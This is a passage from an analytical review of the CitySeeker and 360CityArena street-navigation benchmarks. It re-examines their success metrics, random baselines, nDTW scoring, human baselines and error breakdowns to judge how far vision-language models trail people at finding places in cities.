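Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores 45% of the human result on exact success and 70% on proximity success. Most of this narrowing of the gap comes from chance. As a rough illustration, suppose the model earns 7 points through skill and people earn 16, a ratio of 0.44. If counting finishes within a wide circle adds 14 points of luck to each score, the scores become 21 and 30 and the ratio rises to 0.70, although neither the model nor people have become better at finding things.

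Adjusting for the floor removes most of the effect, giving scores of 0.37 under the exact rule and 0.44 under the proximity rule. The difference between these two scores means little because there are so few exact successes.

The radius test shows the same effect among the models:

| | 40 m | 50 m | 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 17.7% | 21.1% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 18.3% | 23.1% |
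| Random choice | 8.8% | 13.9% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B relative to random choice | 2.0 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Models that beat random choice, out of 27 | 21 | 15 | 9 |

Most models no longer beat chance when the tolerance is increased by 20 metres. Wang and colleagues don't give human scores at 40 or 60 metres, so readers can't check how the extra tolerance affects the human lead.

The exact rule removes most of the luck but adds another kind, because exact success seems to depend heavily on which of several equally good viewpoints the designers happened to mark. On a straight street with the spacing in the printed examples, five to nine nodes lie within 50 metres of the goal, and a crossing adds more. Someone who recognised the right shop and stopped at one of those five to nine nodes at random would hit the marked one between 11% and 20% of the time. When people finished within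 50 metres, they were on the marked node 19% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B was on it 12% of the time, both within that range.

Scoring longer routes separately may be a better way to reduce the effect of luck. SPL helps show which routes the random walker completes by luck. It must be based on proximity success here, since GPT-4o's SPL of 13.3% is higher than its exact and category scores. The random walker never stops, so its path is always 35 steps long, and each success contributes the shortest path divided by 35. Dividing its SPL by its success rate gives 0.27, which corresponds to an average shortest path of 9.6 steps. The random walker therefore succeeds mainly on short routes, and its score on routes near the dataset's average of 18 steps is probably much lower.

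The same division gives 0.70 for people, 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so both models take fairly direct routes when they succeed. It gives 0.29 for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That model beats random choice by two points on proximity success, but it averages 32 steps and its successful routes are about as indirect as a random walker's.

### Why category success is lower than proximity success

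Category success accepts any suitable place in the city, but people score lower on it (13.5%) than on proximity success (30.1%), and so does every model.

One reason is that proximity success doesn't require the agent to be at a suitable place. The other is that Wang and colleagues chose starting points with no similar place nearby and discarded or repaired routes that passed one. An agent therefore usually has to go some distance in another direction to benefit from the category rule.

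Models that roam widely get the highest category scores. The top three, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, finish on average 202, 157 and 175 metres from the marked goal. GPT-4o-mini scores below random choice on proximity success, but it may be better at finding something suitable than its 12.3% suggests.

The category scores still look too low for the rule as described. The software links a place to every node within 50 metres, so many nodes around the goal should be linked to the target itself, and people who stop there should usually meet both rules. An agent on the marked node is also by definition at a suitable place, so category success cannot be lower than exact success under this rule. Yet on requests for basic places such as banks, the always-forward policy has 0.7% exact success and only 0.2% category success. The calculation may be stricter than the description, or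 may count only places other than the marked one. Either way, the 13.5% is weak evidence about how often people found something that would have met the need.

### Why better searchers finish farther away

| | Average steps | Proximity success | Final distance | Reported nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llava-Qwen2-7B | 5.0 | 6.9% | 98.1 | 49.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 9.1 | 9.2% | 101.1 | 58.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 18.4 | 17.3% | 121.8 | 121.2 |
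| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 18.3% | 125.4 | 136.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 24.6 | 21.1% | 122.6 | 147.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.6 | 12.3% | 202.0 | 325.2 |
| Random choice | 35.0 | 13.9% | 112.4 | 128.3 |
| People | not reported | 30.1% | 143.5 | 178.6 |

People succeed more than twice as often as random choice but finish 31 metres farther from the goal on average. The distances appear to be straight-line distances in metres, although Wang and colleagues call the measure "shortest-path distance".

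For example, suppose a street runs east and west from the start, and the only café is 100 metres to the east. One agent never moves, so it always fails and its average final distance from the café is 100 metres. Another picks a direction at random and walks until it reaches the café or has gone 300 metres the wrong way. It succeeds half the time, but its failures end 400 metres from the café, so its average is 200 metres. The second agent is clearly more useful, even though its average distance is twice as large.

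Something similar must happen in the human data. Successful episodes end 0 to 50 metres from the goal, so people's failures must end 184 to 205 metres away on average for the overall average to be 143.5 metres. The same calculation gives 122 to 131 metres for random choice. A person who takes the wrong street tends to keep walking along it, while a random walker keeps undoing its own moves. Some people who finished far away may also have found another suitable place.

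The always-forward policy's average final distance is 100.8 metres, about the same as for a model that takes five steps, although 35 moves should have taken it hundreds of metres away. The policy may be moving back and forth between neighbouring nodes, which is another reason to prefer random choice as the floor.

A more basic problem is that *CitySeeker* doesn't make clear what its nDTW column measures. Ilharco and colleagues defined nDTW as a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better. For their version, Wang and colleagues cite *FLAME* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a study of a navigation agent trained to follow written directions. *FLAME* reports nDTW as a percentage, where higher is still better, and its agent scored 54.56 on Touchdown's test routes. In *CitySeeker* the values run from 49.8 to 325.2, and Wang and colleagues treat lower as better. They print no formula, so only their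 code could show how they calculated the values.

The values are what we would expect if the software divided the DTW total by the number of nodes on the reference path and left out the rest of the formula. An agent that stayed at the start of a straight route would then score half its distance to the goal, because that is its average distance from the evenly spaced reference nodes. Llava-Qwen2-7B, which hardly moves, has an nDTW of 49.8, about half its final distance of 98.1.

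On this reading, the score penalizes exploration. With nodes 20 metres apart, the motionless agent on the east-west street scores 50. The agent that guesses a direction scores 0 when it is right and 450 when it is wrong, because every step away from the café adds to the total. Its average is 225, which is worse than not moving. This would explain why the model with the best nDTW in CitySeeker also has the lowest proximity success. Applying the missing exponential would put the score back between 0 and 1, but the motionless agent would still score better than one that walked the wrong way.

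It also weakens one of the benchmark's conclusions. Wang and colleagues plot nDTW against the number of steps and find low values below 20 steps and widely scattered ones at about 35, which they attribute to errors accumulating on long routes. Errors may well accumulate, but a total that grows with every node visited would produce much the same plot even if the decisions were equally good throughout.

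### The map experiment

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B a map along with the street view at every step. The map showed the agent's position, heading and full planned route, as a phone map would. The prompt told the model to use the map to work out the best next move, then choose the matching street view. Both models attempted the whole test set.

| | Exact | Proximity | Reported nDTW |
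|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without map | 2.4% | 18.3% | 136.9 |
| GPT-4o with map | 0.9% | 11.7% | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B without map | 2.6% | 21.1% | 147.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B with map | 0.2% | 7.6% | 54.4 |

With the route displayed in front of them, both models fell below random choice on proximity success, while their nDTW improved sharply.

Wang and colleagues offer three explanations, based on the models' written reasoning. First, the models read the map badly. For instance, they had trouble choosing the view behind them when they faced north and the route led south, and they often placed themselves near the destination when they had not left the start. Second, they failed to connect the map with the street. A model might correctly infer a left turn and then select the front view, even though the prompt labelled the left view. Third, they became "map followers" that focused on the blue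 line and neglected to look for a place that met the need.

The third explanation is hard to reconcile with the scores. The blue line ends at the goal, so a model that followed it would arrive even if it ignored the shops. It might still stop too early or too late, but better route-following should have raised proximity success, which instead fell by almost two thirds.

Early stopping would account for both changes. With the map, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores 7.6% on proximity success and 54.4 on nDTW, close to the scores of Llava-Qwen2-7B (6.9% and 49.8), which stops after five steps. Early stopping would also fit the observation that models mistook the start for the destination. If so, the improved nDTW reflects shorter walks and is little evidence of how well the models followed the line. Wang and colleagues don't report average steps or final distances for the map runs, either of which would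 help test this explanation.

The experiment covers two models, one style of map and one prompt, with no human scores for comparison, so it is weak evidence about maps in general. But a model given the route doesn't need urban commonsense, such as the fact that offices attract cafés or that a McDonald's has a restroom, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B still failed in 92% of episodes. Trouble with directions and with when to stop can evidently produce scores this low even when the model doesn't have to infer where to look.

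## CitySeeker: human participants and the breakdown by type of need

CitySeeker's human scores come from ten students, five undergraduate and five graduate. Wang and colleagues chose them for their availability and familiarity with navigation tasks, looked for a mix of genders and cultural backgrounds, and paid them $15 an hour. The students had the same 35-step limit as the models.

Three of the ten students had lived in at least three of the benchmark's cities. Wang and colleagues don't name those cities or report whether the other seven had lived in any of them. They also give no individual scores, so readers can't separate the results of people who were searching from those of people who may have remembered the area. Familiarity would raise the human score, but the hourly pay may have lowered it, since participants earned the same whether or not they found the place.

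### How many episodes people attempted

Wang and colleagues don't state how they assigned the 1,257 test episodes to the ten participants. An even split would give each person about 126, which seems feasible, while having everyone do all of them would require 12,570 attempts. By contrast, *Where to Look* (2026), a test of navigation in indoor simulators, states that five volunteers each completed 100 tasks, 25 from each of its four categories.

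CitySeeker sorts its requests into seven categories, and the number of episodes in each can be inferred from the published percentages. On public transport requests, for example, the models' scores rise in steps of about 1.8 points (1.8%, 3.6%, 5.4%, 7.1% and so on), which corresponds to one success in 56 episodes. The same reasoning gives episode counts for the other six categories, and the seven counts add up to exactly 1,257. With these counts, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's category scores convert to 265 successes in total, or 21.1%, which matches its published overall score.

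The human percentages don't match the models' episode counts. People scored 34.9% on public transport, but with 56 episodes, 19 successes would be 33.9% and 20 would be 35.7%. The human scores in four other categories also don't correspond to a whole number of successes. Weighting the human category scores by the models' episode counts gives 29.8% overall, not the published 30.1%.

The participants therefore probably did not attempt every test episode exactly once. They may have attempted only a sample, or repeated some episodes. The smallest number of attempts that can produce 34.9% is 43, with 15 successes. Alternatively, Wang and colleagues may have averaged the ten participants' individual percentages, in which case the figures wouldn't have to fit any simple fraction.

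The margins of error below are calculated as if people made as many attempts in each category as the models did and all attempts were independent. The true margins are wider if people made fewer attempts or if the ten students differed much in skill.

### Why people fail seven times out of ten

The participants' 30.1% success rate seems low for adults trying to find a bank or a café. Wang and colleagues examined failed routes and interviewed participants, and concluded that people usually understood what to look for but searched inefficiently. Participants described streets that looked alike and had few signs. They forgot which streets they had already tried and walked in loops until they had used all 35 steps.

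Some participants also saw a suitable place but walked on "just to see what's around the next corner". This suggests they were not trying very hard to stop at the right moment, which would lower the human score for a reason unrelated to their ability to navigate. Others missed signs because they were reading English as a second language or didn't know the local brands.

Some failures must also come from the scoring rule, since proximity success gives no credit for reaching a suitable café far from the marked one. Wang and colleagues have no error category for this, so they either left such episodes unlabelled or counted them as another kind of mistake.

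Wang and colleagues compare the causes of human failures with those of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the best model overall. Multiplying each share by the overall failure rate (69.9% for people, 78.9% for the model) gives a rough share of all episodes:

| Main cause | People: share of failures | People: share of all episodes | Qwen2.5-VL-32B: share of failures | Qwen2.5-VL-32B: share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
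| Strategy and navigation | 60.7% | 42% | 40.5% | 32% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 19.1% | 13% | 32.9% | 26% |
| Perception and execution | 20.2% | 14% | 26.6% | 21% |

Strategy and navigation errors are wrong turns at important junctions, stopping too early and walking past the goal. Knowledge and reasoning errors are what Wang and colleagues call underthinking (missing what a place offers) and overthinking (drawing conclusions from too little evidence). Perception and execution errors are missed or misread signs, answers in the wrong format, and reasoning that doesn't use what the model has just correctly described.

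The share of episodes that failed because of errors in knowledge and reasoning was about 13 percentage points higher for the model than for people, and the share that failed because of errors in perception and execution was about 7 points higher. The share that failed because of errors in strategy and navigation was about 10 points lower. These differences add up to the 9-point gap in success.

The model may have fewer strategic failures only because something else went wrong first, so the lower count doesn't show that its strategy is better. Each failed episode is assigned one main cause, and a model that doesn't recognise a suitable place can't make the later mistake of knowingly walking past it.

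If Qwen2.5-VL-32B made knowledge and reasoning errors only as often as people do, its overall success rate would rise from 21.1% to about 25%, closing a little under half of the gap. This estimate assumes that the model would succeed in 28.5% of the episodes where it avoided such errors, which is its success rate outside the 26% of episodes that failed because of them. The real effect could be smaller, because the episodes in which the model reasons badly may also be harder in other ways.

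The failure labels are uncertain. They come from a subset of 300 test episodes, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many people labelled them or how often the labellers agreed. The smallest totals that reproduce the published percentages are 89 human failures and 158 model failures, but a model that fails 79% of the time should fail in about 237 of 300 episodes. If only 158 model failures were labelled, about a third are missing labels, possibly because they were hard to explain.

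Given those totals, the share of knowledge failures differs by 14 points, with a margin of about 11 points either way. The difference in strategy and navigation is also larger than its margin, but the difference in perception and execution is not.

Some labels are also debatable. One of Wang and colleagues' examples of overthinking is a model that assumes a CVS Pharmacy is a convenience store. Many branches of CVS, an American pharmacy chain, sell drinks and snacks, so this would be a sensible guess when looking for a drink. Some of the wrong turns in the strategy row come from errors in perception, as when the model misjudges whether a street can lead to the goal.

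Two of the paper's conclusions about these errors don't match its own evidence. Wang and colleagues describe model failures as "predominantly cognitive", but when the failures are split into three groups, knowledge and reasoning accounts for only a third of them, less than strategy and navigation. It is the largest category when they are split into six types. Wang and colleagues also write that the model, unlike humans, "does not suffer from imperfect memory". But the models had no memory of earlier steps in the main experiment, and Wang and colleagues report that most of them visited the same node several times.

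The second model in the error analysis, the smaller InternVL3-8B, had more trouble with basic tasks. Missed or misread visual cues caused 22.2% of its failures, compared with 14.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and badly formatted answers caused 10.8%, compared with 6.3%. Formatting errors made the smaller model fail in about 9% of all episodes and the larger one in about 5%. People had no equivalent problem, so a small part of the human lead comes from the models' difficulty producing the required output.

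### Seven kinds of request

Unlike the error analysis, the breakdown by type of request doesn't depend on someone's judgment about why an episode failed, so it is a separate check on whether models fall behind people mainly on tasks that require urban commonsense.

| Category | Example request | Test episodes (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic places | "Please find the nearest bank." | 465 |
| Brands | "Please find the nearest Starbucks." | 161 |
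| Transit | "Please find the nearest subway station." | 56 |
| Latent places | "Please find the nearest restroom." | 176 |
| Abstract needs | "I'm feeling thirsty and would like something to drink." | 228 |
| Accessible places | "Please find the nearest bank with an accessible entrance." | 67 |
| Subjective preferences | "Please find the nearest romantic restaurant." | 104 |

A latent place is one that the agent may have to infer because it has no sign of its own on the street, such as a restroom inside a McDonald's. The category also includes gyms, cash machines and car parks, though these usually have signs.

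Latent places and abstract needs together make up 404 episodes, about a third of the test set. Basic places make up 37% of the test set but only 19% of the full dataset. The overall scores therefore depend heavily on requests that name an ordinary kind of place and leave little to infer.

The next table gives proximity success, the only measure for which Wang and colleagues publish human results by category. The last column gives the difference between the human and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores in percentage points, with a 95% margin of error.

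| | People | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Best of 27 models | Random choice | Human lead over Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic places | 31.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 16.6% | 9.6 ± 6 |
| Brands | 36.5% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 10.6% | 6.1 ± 10 |
| Transit | 34.9% | 10.7% | 19.6% | 5.4% | 24.2 ± 15 |
| Latent places | 19.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 10.8% | 5.5 ± 8 |
| Abstract needs | 31.5% | 24.1% | 24.1% | 14.9% | 7.4 ± 8 |
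| Accessible places | 16.7% | 9.0% | 17.9% | 16.4% | 7.7 ± 11 |
| Subjective preferences | 29.8% | 20.2% | 26.0% | 13.5% | 9.6 ± 12 |

People beat Qwen2.5-VL-32B in every category, but only on basic places and transit is the difference larger than its margin.

### The transit gap

Wang and colleagues emphasise the largest gap in the table, between the human score of 34.9% on transit and 10.7% for "the best VLM". That label could easily mislead readers, because it refers to Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the best model overall but not the best at finding stations. GPT-4o and MiniCPM-V-2.6 both scored 19.6% on transit, almost twice as much. Against those two, the human lead shrinks from 24 points to 15, with a margin of error of about 16 points.

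However, taking the highest of 27 scores overstates how well the models can do. The 27 models averaged 10.6% on transit. If every model had a true success rate of 10.6%, the highest score on 56 episodes would still be expected to reach about 19% by chance, very close to the actual best score. MiniCPM-V-2.6 probably benefited from such luck, because it did worse than random choice across the whole test set.

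Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using one model throughout, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and its 10.7% happens to be almost exactly what an average model scored. So the human lead on transit is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The model's 10.7% is six successes out of 56, which is compatible with a true rate from 5% to 21%. If the human figure also came from 56 attempts, it would be compatible with a true rate from 24% to 48%.

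The same upward bias affects the rest of the "best of 27" column, especially the smaller categories. On accessible places, Llama-4-Scout scored highest with 12 successes out of 67, compared with 11 for random choice.

### Is the gap widest where commonsense matters?

Wang and colleagues write that people have a clear advantage "especially in tasks requiring urban commonsense", and they give transit and basic places as examples. These are odd examples because both kinds of request name the thing to look for, so nobody has to infer what would meet the need. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues class basic places as direct recognition. Commonsense could still help with where to look, for example if stations tend to be on main roads.

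Latent places and abstract needs depend most on that inference. In these two categories combined, people succeeded in 26.4% of episodes and Qwen2.5-VL-32B in 19.8%, a gap of 6.6 points. In the three categories that name a kind of place or a brand (basic places, brands and transit), people succeeded in 33.2% and the model in 23.2%, a gap of 10 points. The difference between these two gaps is well within the margin of error, so it does not show that models are relatively better at commonsense. But the scores also do not support the idea that the gap is widest in the categories that depend most on inference.

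The comparison looks much the same after subtracting the random-choice score. The model's floor-adjusted score is 0.50 for the two categories that require inference and 0.47 for the three that don't.

Models did best on brands, while latent places, such as restrooms and cash machines, were among the hardest categories. Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell by 16 points between the two, from 30.4% to 14.2%, and people fell by 17, from 36.5% to 19.7%. Wang and colleagues take the models' results to show that they can recognise things but struggle to infer them, but the similar drop among people suggests that latent places are harder for everyone to find in street view.

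Abstract needs were not especially hard for the models. Of the 27 models, 12 scored higher on abstract needs than on basic places, 13 scored lower and 2 scored the same. This is not very surprising, because some of the inferences are very easy. "I'm feeling hungry" requires little more inference than "Please find the nearest restaurant", and more places are acceptable for hunger. A cleaner test would give agents the same start and goal but word the request both ways, so that only the inference differed.

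This doesn't rule out a moderate commonsense deficit. With so few episodes, the gap on latent places and abstract needs could be several points wider than the gap on named places without showing in the data. Proximity success may also hide the deficit, since an agent can get credit for stopping near the right place without knowing why it is right.

The results for accessible places are almost no use for comparing people with models. People scored 16.7%, practically the same as random choice, which beat 25 of the 27 models. Someone looking at a panorama often can't tell whether a restaurant across the road has a step at the door, so they may stop at one that looks suitable but lacks the right description in the map companies' records. That can't be the whole explanation, because the subjective preferences use the same kind of record and people beat random choice there by 16 points. Random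 choice may also have been lucky, as its score on 67 episodes has a margin of error of about 9 points.

### Scores after subtracting chance

Floor-adjusted scores place Qwen2.5-VL-32B between random choice (0) and people (1):

| | People | Random choice | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Floor-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact success | 5.7% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 0.37 |
| Proximity success | 30.1% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 0.44 |
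| Category success | 13.5% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 0.29 |
| SPL | 21.2% | 3.8% | 12.7% | 0.51 |

On these four measures, the best model overall covers 29% to 51% of the gap between chance and human performance. Other models beat it on three of the measures: o4-mini on exact success, by a single episode, GPT-4o-mini on category success, with 0.42, and GPT-4o on SPL, with 0.55.

The SPL figure is the highest in the table partly because the random walker's successful routes are so indirect that its SPL is low relative to the other scores.

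Because of sampling error alone, the 0.44 for proximity success could be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.61, even if people attempted as many episodes as the model did. The evidence is enough to conclude that Qwen2.5-VL-32B does better than chance and worse than these ten students, but not to tell whether it has covered a third of the distance from chance to the students' level or more than half.

By category, the adjusted scores range from 0.76 for brands to 0.18 for transit. Abstract needs come second at 0.55, followed by subjective preferences (0.41), latent places (0.38) and basic places (0.37). Accessible places have no meaningful score, because people and random choice are only 0.3 points apart. Brands may stand out because the request contains the word on the sign. The transit score is fragile, since three more successes would have doubled it. A lack of commonsense does not easily explain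 why basic places, where the model is told exactly what to find, rank no higher than latent places.

### Beijing, New York and the language of the prompt

Besides Qwen2.5-VL-32B and GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues' comparison of English and Chinese prompts included InternVL3-8B:

| Proximity success | Beijing, English | Beijing, Chinese | New York, English | New York, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
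| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 25.9% | 23.9% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 14.6% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.3% | 7.3% | 13.4% | 14.9% |

The largest change was in New York, where InternVL3-8B dropped from 31 successes to 19 in 201 episodes, judging by the percentages. Even that drop is just within the range expected by chance if the two runs are treated as independent samples. In Beijing, two of the models seem to have attempted only 123 episodes, so a language effect of five points could easily have gone undetected.

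With English prompts, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 10 points higher in Beijing than in New York, which is more than the margin of error of about 8 points. GPT-4o-mini scored 6 points higher in New York, about the same as its margin of error, and InternVL3-8B did equally well in both cities.

Wang and colleagues suggest that New York's regular street grid may explain the GPT-4o models' better results there. But if the grid made navigation easier in general, it should also have helped Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which did much worse in New York. Their other explanation, geographic bias in the training data, fits Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed, but InternVL3-8B also comes from China and shows no advantage in Beijing.

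The two cities differ in other ways that could interact with a model's training. Beijing's panoramas presumably come from Baidu and New York's from Google, so the images may differ in quality, style and content. The mix of requests may also differ, which would greatly affect each city's overall score, since one model scores 30% on brand requests and 11% on transit requests. Human scores for each city would help show which is harder to search, but Wang and colleagues publish only the combined figure.

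## 360CityArena: models against people who know the district

In 360CityArena, the five students recruited by Watanabe and colleagues averaged 77.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the highest-scoring model, averaged 17.1%. This gap of 60 percentage points is wider than the 9-point gap between people and the best model in CitySeeker. That doesn't mean the models were worse at finding their way in 360CityArena, because the students already knew the streets and the two benchmarks also have different tasks and rules for ending an episode.

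### How the videos become a network

Takenawa, Sugimoto and colleagues (2025) built the virtual Akihabara before the benchmark existed, so that people could tour the district with an avatar. They describe the process in *Building and Evaluating a Realistic Virtual World for Large Scale Urban Exploration*. Someone walked along each street in both directions with a 360-degree camera overhead. Software steadied the footage, blurred faces and erased the person carrying the camera. It then estimated the camera's position in each frame from the changing view and the known coordinates of the video's start and end.

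Once all the frames are on one map, the software finds the places where frames from different videos meet, treats them as intersections and cuts the videos there. Each stretch of street between two intersections should therefore have two segments, one per direction, which fits the totals of 602 segments and 305 connections.

The software shows the current frame on the inside of a sphere that moves along the recorded path. Red arrows mark the exits at an intersection, and choosing one starts the next segment. A user who turns around sees the nearest frame from the video filmed in the opposite direction.

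The benchmark's agents can move forward by a small, medium or large amount and turn or tilt the camera by roughly 30, 60 or 90 degrees. They can also reset the view to the direction of travel or give an answer. An agent can take an exit only if it can see its arrow, so it may have to look around first. It can't enter a shop or ask anyone for help.

In the standard setting, the model receives the current view, a map marking its position and heading, any picture included in the task, and its own notes from earlier steps. The notes give it an advantage over the models in CitySeeker's main experiment, which had no memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a small handicap because the software shrank its map whenever the input exceeded a size limit.

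An episode can end in four ways:

- The agent gives an answer.
- It uses up its 50 actions, which include camera movements.
- It repeats one action 20 times without changing position.
- It makes five moves in a row that take it farther from the goal.

The last rule is harsh for a search task because an agent that tries the wrong street may not get the chance to turn back.

### Seven tasks and four scoring rules

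Eight annotators who had visited Akihabara wrote the 175 tasks, 25 of each type, and checked inside the environment that each one was solvable.

| Task type | What the agent has to do | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Explore, then say in which cell of a 5 × 5 grid it started | The exact cell |
| Landmark search by name | Go to a named place, such as Doutor Coffee | Stopping within 10 m |
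| Landmark search by image | Go to the place in a photograph | Stopping within 10 m |
| Map navigation | Go from the blue marker on a map to the red one | Stopping within 20 m |
| Vision-language navigation | Follow written directions, turn by turn | Stopping within 10 m |
| Object count | Count, say, the vending machines around a block | Partial credit for near misses |
| Relational spatial reasoning | Find a landmark and name, say, the shop across the street | A matching name |

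For the four tasks that end at a place, the software measures the straight-line distance from the agent's final position to the goal. Map navigation gets the larger radius because the marker covers an area of the map.

GPT-5 judges whether a shop name matches the correct answer. It is also one of the models tested, but it is given only the two names, and it agreed with the majority of human judges in 97.9% of cases. Watanabe and colleagues also checked the results by hand, so favouritism is unlikely to have affected the scores.

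Counting uses mean relative accuracy:

MRA = (1/10) Σ [ |ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ ], for θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

Here y is the true count, ŷ is the agent's answer, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The rule compares the relative error with ten limits, from 50% down to 5%, and gives a tenth of a point for each limit the error is below. An agent that counts eight vending machines when there are nine is off by 11% and gets 0.8. One that counts four when there are three is off by 33% and gets 0.4. The easy tasks average 3.5 objects, so miscounting by one lowers the score a lot.

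### Results by task

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Best of four other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 68.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Landmark search by name | 64.0% | 28.0% | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Landmark search by image | 92.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Map navigation | 92.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Vision-language navigation | 88.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Object count | 45.2% | 24.0% | 2.4% | 18.8% |
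| Relational spatial reasoning | 92.0% | 12.0% | 32.0% | 8.0% |
| Average | 77.3% | 17.1% | 16.3% | 9.0% |

The other four models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and two sizes of InternVL3.5.

Neither Gemini nor GPT-5 is clearly better. Each type has 25 tasks, so one task moves a type's score by 4 points and the overall average by about 0.6 points. Gemini's overall lead amounts to less than two tasks, and it depends on the counting tasks. Across the other six types, GPT-5 averages 18.7% and Gemini 16.0%.

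The usual formula for a margin of error, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), doesn't work well with so few tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in the paper's simulations. For a model that fails all 25 map tasks, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never succeed.

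Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among other methods. It gives 0% to 13% for a model with no successes in 25 tasks, and 75% to 98% for the students' 23 successes. Sampling error therefore can't explain the gap in map navigation. GPT-5's 48% on image search has an interval of 30% to 67%, also below the students' range. The gap is less certain for search by name, where the intervals are 45% to 80% for people and 14% to 48% for Gemini.

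In the localization task, a random guess among 25 cells is right 4% of the time, and four of the six models did no better than that. Watanabe and colleagues don't report results for a random policy on the tasks that involve walking to a goal, so scores on those tasks can't be adjusted for chance.

### Why map navigation is so hard for the models

Only one of the six models' 150 attempts at map navigation succeeded, and it was Claude's. This is surprising because the map shows the start, the goal and, in the standard setting, the agent's current position, so the model doesn't need to know anything about Akihabara or where shops tend to be.

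Longer routes give an agent more chances to take a wrong turn. The average route is 124 metres with 3.3 decision points on easy tasks, 247 metres with 6.4 on medium ones, and 347 metres with 9.0 on hard ones. An agent that picked the right street 70% of the time would choose correctly three times in a row in 34% of attempts, and nine times in a row in 4%.

Even so, one success in 150 is very low. Each intersection has about three exits, one of which leads back. An agent that guessed between the other two would choose correctly at three, six and nine intersections in a row about 12%, 2% and 0.2% of the time, or 5% on average. This crude estimate ignores the need to stop in the right place, but the models did worse than it, which suggests that wrong turns were not the only problem.

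The 50-action budget may be part of the reason. On a hard route, choosing a street nine times leaves 41 actions. If the agent also turns the camera once at every intersection, it has 32 left to cover 347 metres, or about 11 metres per move. That could be generous or tight, depending on how far a "large" move goes, which Watanabe and colleagues don't state.

The rule about moving away from the goal could also end a correct attempt, because some routes have to lead away from the goal at first, for instance to get round a block. If the software measures straight-line distance for this rule, as it does for scoring, an agent that took five moves along such a detour would fail.

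The students' 92% would show that these limits are reasonable if the students worked under them too, but Watanabe and colleagues don't say whether they did.

### What knowing the district adds

All five participants were students who had been to Akihabara before or visit it regularly. Watanabe and colleagues call their result a "local-expert human baseline" and treat it as an upper bound, arguing that a system deployed in one district could also benefit from local familiarity. The 60-point gap is therefore between models and people who know the district. A first-time visitor to Tokyo would presumably do worse than the students, though nobody has measured by how much.

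Familiarity with the district does not seem to be the main reason the students outperform the best model. It should help most with localization and with finding a landmark by name, where a local may simply remember the answer, and least when the task supplies written directions or a map for planning a route. But the students lead by 88 points in map navigation and 76 points in following directions, compared with 36 points in search by name.

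Even if visitors scored only half as well as the students on every task, they would average 39%, more than twice Gemini's score. Familiarity with the district probably explains some of the gap but not most of it. The students may have had other advantages, such as reading Japanese signs easily, and the benchmark doesn't separate these from knowledge of the streets.

Watanabe and colleagues don't explain how they divided the tasks among the five students. The scores suggest that only one student attempted each task. On the six types scored as simply right or wrong, every human percentage is a multiple of 4, as it must be with 25 attempts per type. If all five students had attempted every task, values such as 88.8% or 91.2% would also have been possible. With one student per task, each student would have done about 35 tasks, and the human baseline would rest on 175 attempts.

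These students found landmarks much more often than CitySeeker's participants, who succeeded in 30% of episodes. Local knowledge and nearby goals are more likely explanations than the use of video instead of still panoramas. According to the prompt for landmark searches, the goal is not far from the start. There is also some evidence that video is no easier for people to navigate than still panoramas. Takenawa and colleagues had 19 people follow set routes in their video world, in Google Street View and in an older video interface, then tested their memory of landmarks and turns. Average scores were almost identical, at 11.5, 11.4 and 11.7 out of 18.

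### Newer models

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all date from 2025, and no later results on 360CityArena seem to exist. Ju and colleagues tested newer models in Hong Kong, but on different tasks.

*Lost on Campus* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence on searching for a photographed place outdoors. It tested eight models on 1,500 short walks through 3D reconstructions of parts of a university campus, with the goal 5 to 25 metres from the start. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, stopped within 5 metres of the goal in 49.6% of cases and within 2.5 metres in 25.7%. It came within 5 metres at some point in 67.7% of cases, so in about 18% it reached the area but didn't stop there.

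These scores can't substitute for a result in Akihabara, because the walks are much shorter, the radius is smaller, and a campus has fewer signs and shopfronts to recognise. But a later Gemini model failed half of these short walks, which is some reason to doubt that this kind of search had become easy for models by then.

### Would a larger radius close the gap?

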